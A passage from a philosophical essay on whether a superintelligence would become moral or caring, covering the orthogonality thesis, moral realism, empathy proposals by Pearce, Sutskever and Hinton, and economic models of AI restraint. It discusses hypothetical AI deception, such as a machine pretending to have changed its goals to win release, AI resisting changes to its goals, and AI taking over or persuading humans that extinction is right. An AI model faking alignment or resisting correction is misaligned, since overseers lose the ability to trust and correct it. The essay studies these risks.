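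Externalists, who deny any necessary link between judgement and motive, explain her change differently. They think most decent people want to do what is right, so their behaviour changes when they change their minds about what that is. Externalists also point out that two people may both believe they have a duty to give to famine relief, but only one of them donates.

If externalists are right, then to act morally a superintelligence would need a desire to be moral as well as moral knowledge, and its intelligence wouldn't supply that desire. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) points out that an externalist can still think an AI could commit itself to acting on its moral judgements, even though those judgements don't motivate it on their own. Whether it acts morally would then depend on where the commitment comes from.

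The argument from discovery requires both realism and internalism to be true, and few experts seem to accept both. Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which 65% of specialists on the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% of these specialists would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, which would make the real figure lower.

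The argument also needs a very strong kind of internalism. As the philosopher J. L. Mackie interpreted him, Plato thought that anyone who truly knew the Good would pursue it despite any contrary desire, which is why he was willing to give his philosopher-kings unchecked power. People who expect a superintelligence to be safe because it is wise trust it for much the same reason.

But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contemporary philosophers apparently all reject the idea that moral motivation normally overrides everything else. Internalists now say that a sincere moral judgement brings some motivation, which a stronger desire can defeat. Their view is therefore consistent with a machine that judges killing to be wrong and has some motivation not to kill, but kills everyone anyway because its desire for paperclips is stronger.

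Many internalists make an even weaker claim, that moral judgements necessarily motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither. *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* concedes in a footnote that other motives could outweigh a moral belief, so even a perfectly rational agent might not be moral. To justify the word "likely", the essay therefore needs a further reason to think the competing motives would usually be weak, and it doesn't give one.

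### Would a better reasoner find the truth?

The second premise, that a superintelligence would discover the moral truths, is more plausible. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog supports it in *Can AI do philosophy?* by comparing AI with humans. Evolution selected our ancestors for having children, and being right about the nature of time didn't help them do that. Yet evolution gave us a general ability to reason that also works on philosophical questions. Developers want AI to think clearly about important subjects, which is a more promising starting point, so philosophical skill might come with superintelligence.

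Bentham's Bulldog gives about 60% odds that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. Even if AIs don't find them, Bentham's Bulldog thinks they will probably get closer than humans.

The main difficulty is that moral conclusions are hard to check. A superintelligence with mistaken ideas about physics would notice when its rockets missed, but no such failure would reveal its mistakes about ethics. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that careful reasoning may only make a mind's beliefs consistent with one another. A utilitarian who thinks only happiness matters and a Kantian who thinks some acts are wrong whatever their results could reflect for a million years, remove every contradiction from their views, and still disagree.

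The researcher Carl Shulman has proposed a way around this. Developers would train several superintelligences to reason in different ways, test them on questions in mathematics, science and forecasting whose answers people can check, and then ask the best performers moral questions. This might work if good moral reasoning resembles good forecasting. But someone can forecast wars very well without knowing whether they are just, and Bentham's Bulldog grants that reaching the right moral view may depend on starting with the right intuitions. A mind that had never felt pain might not see what is bad about it, though an AI trained on human writing could pick up our view of it.

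As a reader of the six-step essay objected, an AI could be intelligent enough to overpower humanity long before it was intelligent enough to settle ethics. Even if every mind would eventually reach the moral truth, humanity might not survive until then.

### Parfit's man and his Tuesdays

One reason to think intelligence could change a final goal comes from Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, though he minds it as much as anyone would when Tuesday comes. He makes no factual mistake. He knows that an operation on a Tuesday will hurt as much as on any other day, that he will be the one in pain, and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar.

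It is hard to disagree with Parfit that the man's indifference to pain on future Tuesdays is irrational. If Parfit is right, Hume was wrong to think that reason can't criticise what we ultimately want, and a fully rational mind would care about pain on a future Tuesday as much as on any other day. By the same reasoning, it might see that suffering is worth preventing and that filling the universe with paperclips would be a waste.

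It is less clear that making the man more *intelligent* would cure him. Suppose he has an operation booked for Wednesday that will hurt a little. On Monday he pays £10 to move it to Tuesday, when the clinic will have no anaesthetic, because he doesn't care about agony on a future Tuesday. When the surgeon starts on Tuesday, he does care, and he pays another £10 to stop and come back on Wednesday, so he has spent £20 to end up with his original appointment.

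A more intelligent man would foresee this. He could avoid the waste by giving up his strange preference or by telling the surgeon on Monday to ignore anything he says on Tuesday. On Monday he would prefer the second plan, because it spares him Wednesday's ache with no downside that he cares about. His extra intelligence would therefore lead him to have the operation without anaesthetic, and the surgeon would ignore him when he screamed.

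Bostrom allows that there may be moral facts that any fully rational agent would understand and be motivated to act on. But he thinks an agent could be superb at prediction and planning and still lack some other ability that full rationality requires, or one needed to understand those facts.

A defender of the argument from discovery can reply that it would be strange if a mind that had learned the many abstract truths of physics, mathematics and human psychology couldn't learn the moral ones. That is a fair point about ignorance, but Parfit's man knows all the ordinary facts. If he is missing a further fact, that he has a reason to avoid agony on Tuesdays, we still need to know whether greater intelligence would reveal it to him. Calling a superintelligence "fully rational" doesn't answer this, because if full rationality includes having sensible goals, this assumes what the argument is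 supposed to prove.

### Dung's replies

Dung considers two arguments that a superintelligence would have to be moral. One is that moral reasoning is part of general reasoning, so a mind can't excel at general reasoning and be hopeless at moral reasoning. Dung is willing to accept this. A superintelligence might give the best answers anyone has ever given to the question "What ought I to do?" and write the best papers on ethics. But he thinks this ability wouldn't change its goals. If it wanted only paperclips, it would have no motive to act on the conclusions of its papers. He compares it to a footballer who wants his team to win and so has no reason to start supporting the other side.

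This is a good answer to anyone who thinks skill at moral reasoning is enough by itself, since some of the ethics professors condemned eating meat and then ate it for dinner.

Dung's distinction between goals and abilities works less well against the philosopher Peter Railton, whom he also discusses. Railton suggests that minds learn to respond to evidence and to what matters ethically by connected routes, so developers might be unable to remove one ability without damaging the other. If responding to someone's pain includes being moved by it, this is a claim about goals as well as abilities, and Dung can't answer it just by distinguishing the two. He says that a critic of the orthogonality thesis would have to show that a mind needs certain goals to acquire certain abilities, and Railton's idea, in its strong form, is that a mind does need them.

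Railton's claim is empirical, and the evidence so far is thin. He appeals partly to cognitive deficits in psychopathic people, but studies of their empathy and moral judgement have found deficits that are modest, inconsistent or absent.

Dung also has to explain why humans so often rethink their goals if a superintelligence wouldn't. He suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we never revise. This seems inadequate, because a moral conviction can override even a basic drive. Hunger strikers still want food, but some starve to death for a principle. His better suggestion is that the processes that give many AI systems their goals may be separate from their reasoning in a way that ours are not.

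The second argument that Dung considers combines realism with internalism. He grants the strong version of internalism, on which no one can sincerely judge an act right without being moved to do it, but denies that this shows a superintelligence would act morally. He thinks internalism is a claim about which states of mind count as moral judgements, not a prediction about how a mind changes as it learns more. An internalist can accept that a superintelligence might announce that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. The internalist can say that the machine never made a genuine moral judgement, which Dung calls "not comforting."

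Suppose, by analogy, that we count people as real friends only if they would help us move house. By definition, no real friend would then refuse, but the definition doesn't make anyone more likely to help.

A machine that had every other ability of a superintelligence but couldn't make genuine moral judgements would be just as able to kill us. A critic could object that it wouldn't be a superintelligence, because a superintelligence is supposed to surpass us at everything, including moral judgement, but that only changes what we call the machine.

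There is a more serious objection to Dung's claim that the amoralist's failure to make real moral judgements has nothing to do with intelligence. The claim fits Hare's view well, but some philosophers, including John McDowell, think that a virtuous person sees a situation more completely than others do, and that anyone who saw it the same way would be moved to act. On this view, the amoralist is missing something real, which a more intelligent mind might notice.

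So Dung's reply defeats the usual version of the argument, but not every possible version. To defend the argument in McDowell's style, someone would have to show that intelligence alone can produce this fuller way of seeing, and nobody has. It might also take a decent upbringing, or a capacity for feeling that the machine doesn't have. Bostrom's suggestion that a machine might lack the necessary faculty applies here too.

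### Does the risk argument use "intelligence" in two senses?

Dung's machine becomes brilliant while its goal stays fixed. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, suspect that this picture depends on an ambiguity. They reconstruct the usual argument for worrying about AI like this:

1. People may well build a superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
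2. An AI could combine any degree of intelligence with any goal.
3. So a superintelligent AI might wipe out humanity.

They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first it means general intelligence, the kind humans have but more of it. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to pursue a given goal without questioning it. If so, the conclusion doesn't follow, just as the fact that feathers are light in weight doesn't show that no feather is black.

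To make the problem vivid, Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go-playing program. Those who worry about AI expect it to have some thoughts but not others:

| The program is supposed to think | The program is supposed never to think |
|---|---|
| I can't win if somebody turns me off. | Some things matter more than winning at Go. |
| I could rob a bank and bribe my opponent. | It is more honourable to win by playing well. |
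| I should kill all humans to improve my chances. | It is better to keep a promise than to break it, other things being equal. |

A game-playing program that thought only about the board would be harmless. To become dangerous, it would have to consider the wider world. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that could think of murder as a way to win wouldn't also wonder whether winning was worth it. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who keeps asking what the problem really is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

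But the general still wants to win the war. She has changed an instrumental goal, and people who fear AI have always expected AI to change its instrumental goals.

This is close to Häggström's answer. He argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, because a machine needs only to be extremely good at achieving its goal to escape our control, and he can't think of any kind of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal. He also thinks that Müller and Cannon's table conflates considering a claim with agreeing with it. A superintelligence could certainly consider whether keeping promises is better than breaking them, because we can, but whether it would agree depends on whether the claim is true. Greater intelligence makes a mind less likely to believe falsehoods, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "better for winning at Go", then the claim about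 promises is false, other things being equal, so a very intelligent Go program would reject it.

A moral realist will object that this isn't what "better" means, so Häggström tries some meanings that don't depend on the program's goal. For example, if "wrong" means "against the Ten Commandments", the program can easily work out that killing everyone would be wrong. But its goal concerns Go, not the Commandments, so it can carry on anyway.

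Häggström says this would be avoided only if morality were objective, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn it, and any such agent that learned it would act on it. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it, but he admits that if it is true, it defeats most of his case, because a superintelligence could not then keep a goal like making paperclips, as he had assumed. He acknowledges that this assumption makes his reasoning a little circular.

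Häggström still has the stronger case. The risk argument doesn't need to switch between two meanings of "intelligence", so Müller and Cannon are wrong to call it invalid. Their doubt about whether a mind could think that widely and keep a terrible goal remains, but it again depends on whether an amoralist is possible. They recognise this when they ask whether there can be "moral insight without moral motivation", but they leave the question open. They have usefully identified a premise that people who worry about the risk should defend, but they haven't shown that it is false.

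Armstrong suggested to Häggström that a superintelligence's goals might change until they settled into one of several possible sets, rather than always the same set or almost any set. The result would then depend partly on its initial goals, so designers would still have a good deal of influence.

Häggström adds that the conclusion is about risk, and uncertainty about whether the Tall Order is true doesn't remove that risk. If the risk of catastrophe would otherwise be 10%, and there is a 20% chance that the Tall Order is true and would make us completely safe, the risk is still 8%.

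### Would the true morality favour humans?

Even that calculation is too generous, because it assumes that a superintelligence that acted morally would be good for us. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) lists this as a separate premise that optimists need, and says it would be foolish to bet humanity's future on all of their premises being true. An AI with strict moral rules might never lie to us or kill us, but still not care whether our lives went well.

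A utilitarian AI would want us to be happy, but only because happiness is good wherever it occurs. If the resources needed to keep one happy person alive could instead run a thousand equally happy digital minds, a strict utilitarian would choose the digital minds. Häggström describes a more extreme case from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the AI turns all the matter it can reach into "hedonium", whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure. Human brains are unlikely to be that arrangement, so we would all die.

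Bostrom suggests a compromise in which the AI gets almost all of the accessible universe and we keep the Milky Way. That would leave a hundred billion galaxies for hedonium, so the universe would lose only about a hundred-billionth of its possible happiness. But an AI that had to maximise happiness would refuse, because our galaxy could be happier too. We could insist on the compromise only if we still had some say over the AI's values, and we would have none if the argument from discovery were right and moral truth determined them.

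Many philosophers think utilitarianism is false, and they may well be right. But if moral truths don't depend on human opinion, they may not suit us. Müller and Cannon say there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, and add that extinction might not involve harming anybody.

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), Bentham's Bulldog argues that we should eventually let carefully tested AIs make most important decisions, and that we should choose what is objectively valuable over what we want when the two conflict. He also proposes a deal in which present human values govern the nearby part of space. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) treats this sort of proposal as a threat to humanity, and argues that utilitarians at AI companies might risk our extinction for the sake of enormous numbers of blissful machines.

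A moral superintelligence could also be unwelcome in smaller ways. In *Living with artificial intelligence*, the philosophers Price and Vold say that we want machines to be ethically superhuman, and they ask whether such machines would end up policing our values. If most ethicists are right that it is bad to eat mammals regularly, a machine that acted on this might close the slaughterhouses. Cows would be better off, but many people would feel that they had lost control of their lives.

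Dung says in a footnote that if our extinction really were morally good, we probably ought not to resist it. In practice, we would never be sure that it was, partly because any machine telling us so would probably argue better than we could. A machine that had discovered that our extinction was good would tell us that morality required it, but so might a machine that was mistaken about ethics, or one that wanted to use our atoms for something else, such as making paperclips, and had noticed that we take moral arguments seriously.

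## Would understanding or needing other minds lead a superintelligence to care about them?

A superintelligence might care about others without discovering any moral truths, just as most parents love their children without needing an argument for it. It might care because it understood other minds so well that it felt what they felt, or because it had to live and work with them. Both have probably helped make humans care about one another, but they did so among creatures with similar bodies, shared genes and roughly equal strength. A superintelligence might have none of these in common with us.

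### Pearce on feeling another's pain

The philosopher David Pearce argues in *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* that an intelligence without empathy is incomplete. He admits that some sociopaths score highly on IQ tests, know that their victims suffer and don't care. But he thinks they know it only in a limited sense. A mind can represent what another mind believes and will do next without representing what it is like to be that mind. In Pearce's view, such a mind is missing a fact about the world, so callousness is partly ignorance.

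Pearce's model for an empathetic superintelligence is mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people who see someone else being touched feel the touch on their own bodies. In his slides *What Is Empathetic Superintelligence?*, he quotes a woman with the condition who can't understand how anyone enjoys bloodthirsty films, because she feels what she sees. He expects a "full-spectrum" superintelligence to have a far more powerful version that covers every creature's feelings. In his view, it could not hurt you carelessly or for fun, because it would feel your pain too.

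Pearce doesn't think a little empathy is enough. He says natural selection gave humans a biased kind that helps them tell allies from rivals and also makes them better interrogators and torturers. He can accept that many perceptive people are cruel, since none of them perceives everything. But his claim is hard to test, because no human has the kind of understanding he describes.

A reader, G Gordon Worley III, objected that the argument assumes a superintelligence would understand others with the same machinery it uses to understand itself, and that if it didn't, there would be no reason to expect empathy. One reply on the same page was that an unfeeling AI could take over the world but wouldn't be a *full-spectrum* superintelligence, because it couldn't understand every subjective point of view.

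This saves Pearce's claim but makes it much less reassuring. To outwit us, a machine would have to predict what we do, but it might never need to know what being human is like.

The reply also argues that a superintelligence would see through the ordinary belief that each of us is a separate, lasting self, and so, if it was rational, would aim for the well-being of all sentient creatures. If that belief is mistaken, a woman who dreads her own toothache tomorrow may have just as much reason to dread a stranger's. But she would be extending a concern she already has. A machine that wants only paperclips may feel no pain, or may not care about its own pain, and then it would have no such concern to extend.

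Even if Pearce is right, we might not like the result. He doubts that a benevolent superintelligence would want "omnivorous killer apes" like us to stay as we are and suggests that it might use our matter to make "a blissful smart angel" instead.

### Sutskever's shared circuits

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, made a similar suggestion in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He thinks companies should try to build an AI that cares about sentient life. He said this may be easier than building one that cares only about humans, because the AI will be sentient too. He thinks humans have some empathy for animals because we "model others with the same circuit that we use to model ourselves", since that is the most efficient way to do it.

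Sutskever didn't claim that an AI would start caring without any help. He said that this "needs to be achieved". But his suggestion would give developers something to work with, if all of the following were true:

1. The machine has feelings, and circuits that represent them.
2. It uses the same circuits to work out what others feel.
3. When it does so, it feels some of what they feel.
4. It minds those feelings.
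5. It responds by helping, even when helping conflicts with its other goals.

Nobody knows whether a machine can have feelings, but Sutskever assumes that a future one will. A machine without feelings couldn't share ours, however accurately it predicted them.

Reusing a self-model to understand another being is efficient only if the two are similar. The nurse can guess how her patient feels about an operation by imagining having it herself, because their brains and bodies are much alike. A machine that its operators pause every night and restart every morning might conclude from its own case that nobody could be afraid of an anaesthetic. It would do better to study what thousands of patients have said and done. Language models begin in roughly this way, by learning to predict human writing, and developers only later train them to speak as a particular assistant. Perhaps a model then represents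 itself using circuits that it first used to represent people. If so, the circuits would be shared, as Sutskever hopes, but this wouldn't show that any feeling came with them.

Sutskever also mentions mirror neurons, brain cells first found in monkeys that fire both when the monkey grasps something and when it watches someone else do so. They are good evidence that brains reuse the circuits for making movements to understand the movements of others. Scientists still disagree about how much they have to do with empathy.

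Even if a mind uses the same circuit to have feelings and to represent other people's, it can keep track of whose feelings are whose. A chess player uses the same skill to work out her opponent's best move as she uses to choose her own, but she doesn't start wanting her opponent to win. Any mind that predicts others needs to keep their desires separate from its own, or it would act on everybody's, and it might keep their pain separate too.

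A machine could also simulate someone else's pain without minding it, since some people don't mind even their own. People with pain asymbolia, a condition found in some people with brain damage, say they feel pain and can point to where it is, but it doesn't bother them. Some of them smile when a doctor pricks them.

A mind that absorbed everyone's feelings would absorb the nasty ones too. Suppose someone is tormenting a patient and enjoying it. The machine would share the tormentor's enjoyment as well as the patient's fear, and if the enjoyment was stronger, it might prefer to let him continue. To side with the patient regardless, it would need to judge that his pleasure doesn't count, and empathy alone can't supply that judgement.

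The machine might also relieve its discomfort without helping us. The hospital visitor who couldn't bear the patient's fear could escape it by leaving the ward, and a machine that could edit its own code might switch off the circuit. It would have a reason to leave the circuit on if it already wanted us to be well, but not if it only wanted to stop feeling bad.

Human treatment of animals is the closest thing we have to a test of whether the motive would be strong enough. We are far more intelligent than cows and chickens, we can tell when they are in pain, and many of us are upset by it. Yet we still slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food. Sutskever concedes that human empathy for animals may not be "big enough", which seems to understate the problem.

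Patel objected that most sentient beings might eventually be AIs, and that there could be trillions or quadrillions of them. A quadrillion AIs would outnumber today's eight billion humans by about 125,000 to one, so an AI that cared equally about every sentient being would usually put the AIs' interests ahead of ours. Sutskever agreed that care for sentient life might not be the best criterion. He would also like to cap the power of the strongest systems, because we "might not like the results" if one pursued even a sensible aim too single-mindedly.

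### Why animals care about partners and young

Animals didn't come to care about one another by understanding one another perfectly. In many species, individuals that cared left more descendants.

The biologist William Hamilton worked out part of the explanation in 1964. A gene for helping relatives can spread if *rb* > *c*, where *r* is how closely the two animals are related, *b* is how many extra young the relative has because of the help, and *c* is how many the helper gives up. Full sisters have an *r* of one half, so a gene for helping a sister can spread if she raises more than two extra young for every one the helper gives up, since her young are fairly likely to carry the same gene. Parents and their young also have an *r* of one half, and the young often die without help, so the benefit of caring for them is large. Between strangers *r* is about zero, so this doesn't explain kindness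 between them.

Unrelated animals can gain by taking turns to help each other, as the biologist Robert Trivers argued in 1971. This may explain why people make friends as well as bargains. If you fall ill and can't return favours for a year, a partner who helps you only for what he gets back will leave, but a friend will stay. If people can tell the difference, they will choose friends as partners, so someone capable of real fondness will do better than someone who is always calculating. Fondness spread because it was useful, but the person who feels it isn't thinking about its uses, so in AI terms, evolution turned an instrumental goal into a final one.

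None of this required much intelligence. Crocodiles guard their nests and carry their hatchlings to the water. Octopuses are much better at puzzles, but they mostly live alone and sometimes eat each other.

Evolution also made us hostile to outsiders. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in May 2026 that competition between bands had made our ancestors loyal to their own group and "extremely nasty to the other tribe". He thinks the race between AI companies is a similar contest, and he doesn't expect it to produce beings that are nice to us (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*).

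How evolution made us care about social life is harder to explain than why. Sutskever told Patel that it is easy to imagine genes connecting the smell of good food to the brain's reward system, because smell has a sensor, but that there is no sensor for being in good standing with other people. The brain has to work that out from a great deal of information, yet almost everyone cares about it, including people with serious mental conditions. He wondered whether genes make us care about whatever happens in a particular place in the brain, but rejected the idea because some people who lose half their brain in childhood end up with all the usual regions in the other half.

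Sutskever's puzzle arises only if understanding our reputation doesn't automatically make us care about it. The puzzle suggests that evolution had to add the caring somehow. Nobody understands how it did this, so developers can't copy the method.

### Fox and Shulman's three paths

A superintelligence wouldn't share our genes, but it might still need our help, at least at first. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, examine three ways greater intelligence might make a mind kinder: it might find kindness useful, it might acquire a lasting disposition to be kind, or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake. They think we can't rely on any of these unless designers deliberately aim for it.

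*Benevolence*, an online encyclopedia entry (JoshuaFox, 2012), lists some reasons why kindness is often useful to people. They help one another to get a favour back, to earn a good reputation, or because their society rewards cooperation and punishes bad behaviour. But these reasons apply to a machine only while humans are roughly as powerful as it is. A machine that could easily defend itself and make whatever it wanted would have little to fear or gain from us. The brighter players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma were in a similar position when the game was likely to end soon, and most stopped cooperating.

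A lasting disposition could outlive the need for it. Suppose a machine wants as many resources as possible, and its developers will release it only if they believe it will always leave humans a tenth of them. It has two options:

| | What the machine gets |
|---|---|
| Change itself so that it will always keep the bargain | 90% of the resources |
| Pretend to have changed, and get away with it | 100% |
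| Pretend to have changed, and get caught | Nothing |

If the chance of getting caught is *p*, pretending gives the machine 100 × (1 − *p*) percent on average, so really changing is better for it only if *p* is greater than 10%. A machine could therefore have a selfish reason to become permanently trustworthy, even towards people who would later be powerless. But it would have this reason only if humans could inspect or test it well enough to catch a liar cleverer than they are, and could do so before they lost the power to refuse.

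The remaining possibility is that the machine starts to value people for their own sake. People sometimes come to value something for its own sake after first wanting it as a means to something else. A student might volunteer at a hospice to improve her CV and still volunteer there ten years later because she is fond of the residents. In the entry, Fox calls this a moral shift and credits the idea to Immanuel Kant. Fox says a sufficiently powerful AI would be unlikely to undergo one, for the same reason that Häggström's paperclip machine would keep its goal.

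The student's goals, though, changed gradually, without her deciding to change them or noticing that they had. A machine's goals might change the same way, especially during training, before it knew enough to protect them. But it could just as easily grow attached to something else useful, such as computing power.

### Restraint without care

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, by the economist Henry Thompson (2025), is more optimistic about the usefulness of kindness, or at least of restraint. Thompson imagines a superintelligence that gives human welfare no weight and whose goal is to make paperclips, for which it needs zinc that humans own. If a government can punish theft severely enough, the superintelligence will buy the zinc. Thompson then considers what happens when humans' advantages are removed one at a time.

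Suppose nobody can punish a superintelligence, but it has rivals and people are free to move between them. If it steals everything from its people, they will leave and it will have nothing to steal next year. So it takes less, like a landlord who doesn't want to lose his tenants.

Now suppose there is nowhere to go. The machine still has an interest in how much people produce. Say they make 100 units of goods a year. If it takes all of them, people starve and it gets 100 units once. If it takes 40, people survive and it gets 40 every year. A patient machine that values each year's goods at 90% of the previous year's will value that stream at 40 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 400 units, so it will let people live. An impatient one that uses 50% will value the stream at only 80 units, so it will take everything now. With these numbers, the machine spares people if its rate is above 60%.

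In Thompson's bleakest case, the machine has no long-term stake in what happens to us. People could still refuse to produce more than they need to survive, leaving nothing worth stealing, so the machine would have to pay in advance for anything else it wanted. Thompson bases this on the economist Peter Leeson's work on bandits in precolonial Africa, who traded on credit with people they could have robbed.

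Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires a machine that we can't punish or escape and that doesn't think far enough ahead. This usefully corrects the idea that a powerful machine with bad goals would necessarily destroy us straight away. But our bargaining power in the last two cases comes from making something that the machine can't get more easily without us. In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the economist Gregory Clark describes how Britain's working horses lost that advantage as engines spread. Their number fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million in 1924, even though their owners hadn't become any crueller.

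Developers could give an AI goals that make restraint easier. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, suggests building AIs whose demands we could satisfy with few resources, if we can't make them reliably safe. Suppose a machine has a 60% chance of seizing power and gets nothing if it fails. If its goal is to have as many paperclips as possible, and it values each one equally, we would have to offer it more than 60% of what it could get by winning. But if its goal is only a million paperclips, we could give it a small factory and it would have no reason to take the risk.

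It would then leave us alone, which is much better than killing us. But it wouldn't care about us, and it might stop leaving us alone if we failed to supply the paperclips one year.

### Cannon's reply

Lincoln Cannon's *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (2010) replies to a talk in which Fox presented these ideas. (He is not the Cannon who wrote with Müller.) Cannon agrees that developers should carefully engineer benevolence into a superintelligence, because assuming it will appear by itself would be far too risky. But he thinks Fox was too quick to dismiss the possibility that it might.

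Fox used our treatment of horses to illustrate what happens to beings that can't reward or punish us. Cannon answers that the animal rights movement has been gaining influence, even though animals can't do either. He is right that people sometimes protect the powerless. But they do so because they can already feel sympathy, and Fox was asking how a mind with only practical reasons to be kind would behave.

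Cannon also wonders whether pursuing a goal ruthlessly would be self-defeating. A machine that wanted to make money would undermine its own goal if it destroyed the economy that gave money its value, and he doubts that such a machine would count as superintelligent. That argument may work for money, but a machine that wanted to eliminate cancer could do it by killing everyone who might develop it. Even a machine that needed people might value them only for their usefulness, as a farmer might value cattle.

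Cannon makes a better point about flexibility. Fox argued that a superintelligence wouldn't drift towards benevolence as humans sometimes do, because it wouldn't have our competing goals. Cannon replies that even existing computer programs have competing goals, and that a mind too rigid to adjust them might not be very intelligent. So we can't assume a superintelligence would keep its original goals forever, though flexibility could also make a kind machine indifferent.

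Finally, Cannon doubts that a civilization could survive long enough to gain enormous powers without becoming more benevolent. He also doubts that an inflexible superintelligence could last under the pressures that, in his view, made humans kinder. His argument has some merit, since countries with nuclear weapons have had to learn some restraint towards other countries that could retaliate. But a group of superintelligences might similarly learn to treat one another decently while ignoring us, and a superintelligence with no rivals would face no such pressure.

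### Hinton's mothers and babies

Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, thinks developers must build care into AI deliberately. At a conference in August 2025, he predicted that any smart AI would soon want to stay alive and gain more control (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He doesn't expect humans to keep such a machine subservient. He proposed giving it "maternal instincts" instead because, he said, a baby controlling its mother is the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

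Hinton's example of a mother and baby is well chosen because a baby has almost none of the bargaining power that Thompson and Fox discuss. It can't punish its mother, pay her or go to someone else. She gets up at three in the morning because she wants it to be all right. Hinton adds that most superintelligent mothers wouldn't want to lose this instinct, because they wouldn't want us to die. The usual argument that an AI would resist changes to its goals would then work in our favour.

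But real mothers don't always care for their babies. In *Mother Nature* (1999), the anthropologist Sarah Hrdy shows that mothers in many societies have abandoned newborns when they had too little food or help. Mothers also tend to put their own children ahead of other people's, so it would matter a lot whom an AI saw as its "baby". According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, Hinton hopes that countries will cooperate on designing nurturing AI, since they all want AI to support people and not replace them.

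Good parents also overrule their children and expect them to grow up. Pearce points out in his slides that adults aren't "baby-friendly" in the sense of wanting babies to stay as they are. We educate them until they become adults. A devoted superintelligence might likewise want to change us.

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same conference, said that Hinton had framed the problem wrongly. She wants AI that preserves people's dignity and their power to run their own lives, and a baby has very little of that power. This is a strong objection to the relationship Hinton describes, but it doesn't provide a way to keep control of a machine much cleverer than we are. Hinton settles for a machine that acts like a mother because he thinks we can't keep that control.

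Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called Hinton's proposal a simplified version of his own. He wants to build systems that can act only to achieve set goals, within guardrails that their designers have wired in. Some guardrails would be simple rules, such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. Others would be broader, including empathy and subservience to humans, although Hinton had just said that subservience wouldn't work. LeCun compares the guardrails to animal instincts. He notes that parental instincts also lead people and many other animals to look after helpless creatures of other species, including some they would normally eat.

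That is the most hopeful part of the comparison, since an instinct to care for one kind of being might extend to others. But LeCun's two kinds of guardrail are very different to build. Designers can give a robot a sensor that detects people near its arm, but empathy is more like Sutskever's example of social standing, which no sensor can detect.

The philosopher Paul Thagard holds that an emotion combines a judgement about a situation with the brain's perception of changes in the body, such as a racing heart. If so, a machine without a body like ours couldn't feel what a mother feels, although it might copy her behaviour. Pearce is less sure that lacking such a body would be a barrier. He thinks an AI built from neural networks might have something that worked like a constant flood of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding between mothers and babies.

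The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to calling these systems beings. He says that language models are "interactive fiction", trained to predict the words of actual beings, and that Hinton confuses the models with the beings. Lichtenberg writes that much of the urgency disappears if Marcus is right. That seems wrong, because a machine can be dangerous without feeling anything. If Marcus is right, a machine couldn't come to care in the way Sutskever suggests, because it would have no feelings to share. But developers might still be able to give it the final goal of keeping people well, and we would be much safer with that machine than with one that felt our pain and did nothing about it.

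Hinton hasn't explained how to build such a goal either. His most specific suggestion is to choose training data carefully, just as parents wouldn't teach a child to read from the diaries of serial killers. He said in May 2026 that hardly anyone was putting much effort into making AIs care about us. In September he still said of AIs that "their main concern is not our well-being" (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). He thinks their main concern is to achieve whatever goal we give them.

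## Have AI models gained emotional and moral understanding as they became more capable?

They have, but unevenly. Language models score well above the average person on standard tests of emotional intelligence, and stronger models are better at working out what others believe. People still do better on some harder tests of reading emotions, and on one of these the strongest models barely beat much smaller ones. Larger models agree more closely with human moral judgements, but this doesn't establish that their judgements are better.

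All of this concerns cognitive empathy and moral judgement, and even the fraudster on the hospital ward could have plenty of both.

### Emotional intelligence tests

The best-known evidence comes from Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro's *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (2025). In December 2024 and January 2025, they gave six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, five tests that measure emotional intelligence as an ability. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people who took the tests when psychologists first tried them out.

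Two of the tests are about understanding emotions. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and test-takers choose whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The other three tests are about managing emotions, and one of them contains the question about Mei Ling and her sick relatives. In another, a colleague tells you in tears that he is losing his job, ten minutes before you have a meeting. The options include listening until he calms down and risking being late, or cancelling the meeting and taking him for coffee.

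| What the test asks | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| What someone in a bad situation should do (Mei Ling) | 78% | 52% |
| Which emotion someone feels (Alfonso) | 78% | 60% |
| Which two emotions someone feels | 85% | 67% |
| What you would think when upset at work | 86% | 56% |
| What you would do when someone at work is upset | 75% | 45% |

The models did best on the test about being upset at work. They presumably weren't upset themselves, so for them it tested whether they knew which thoughts calm people down.

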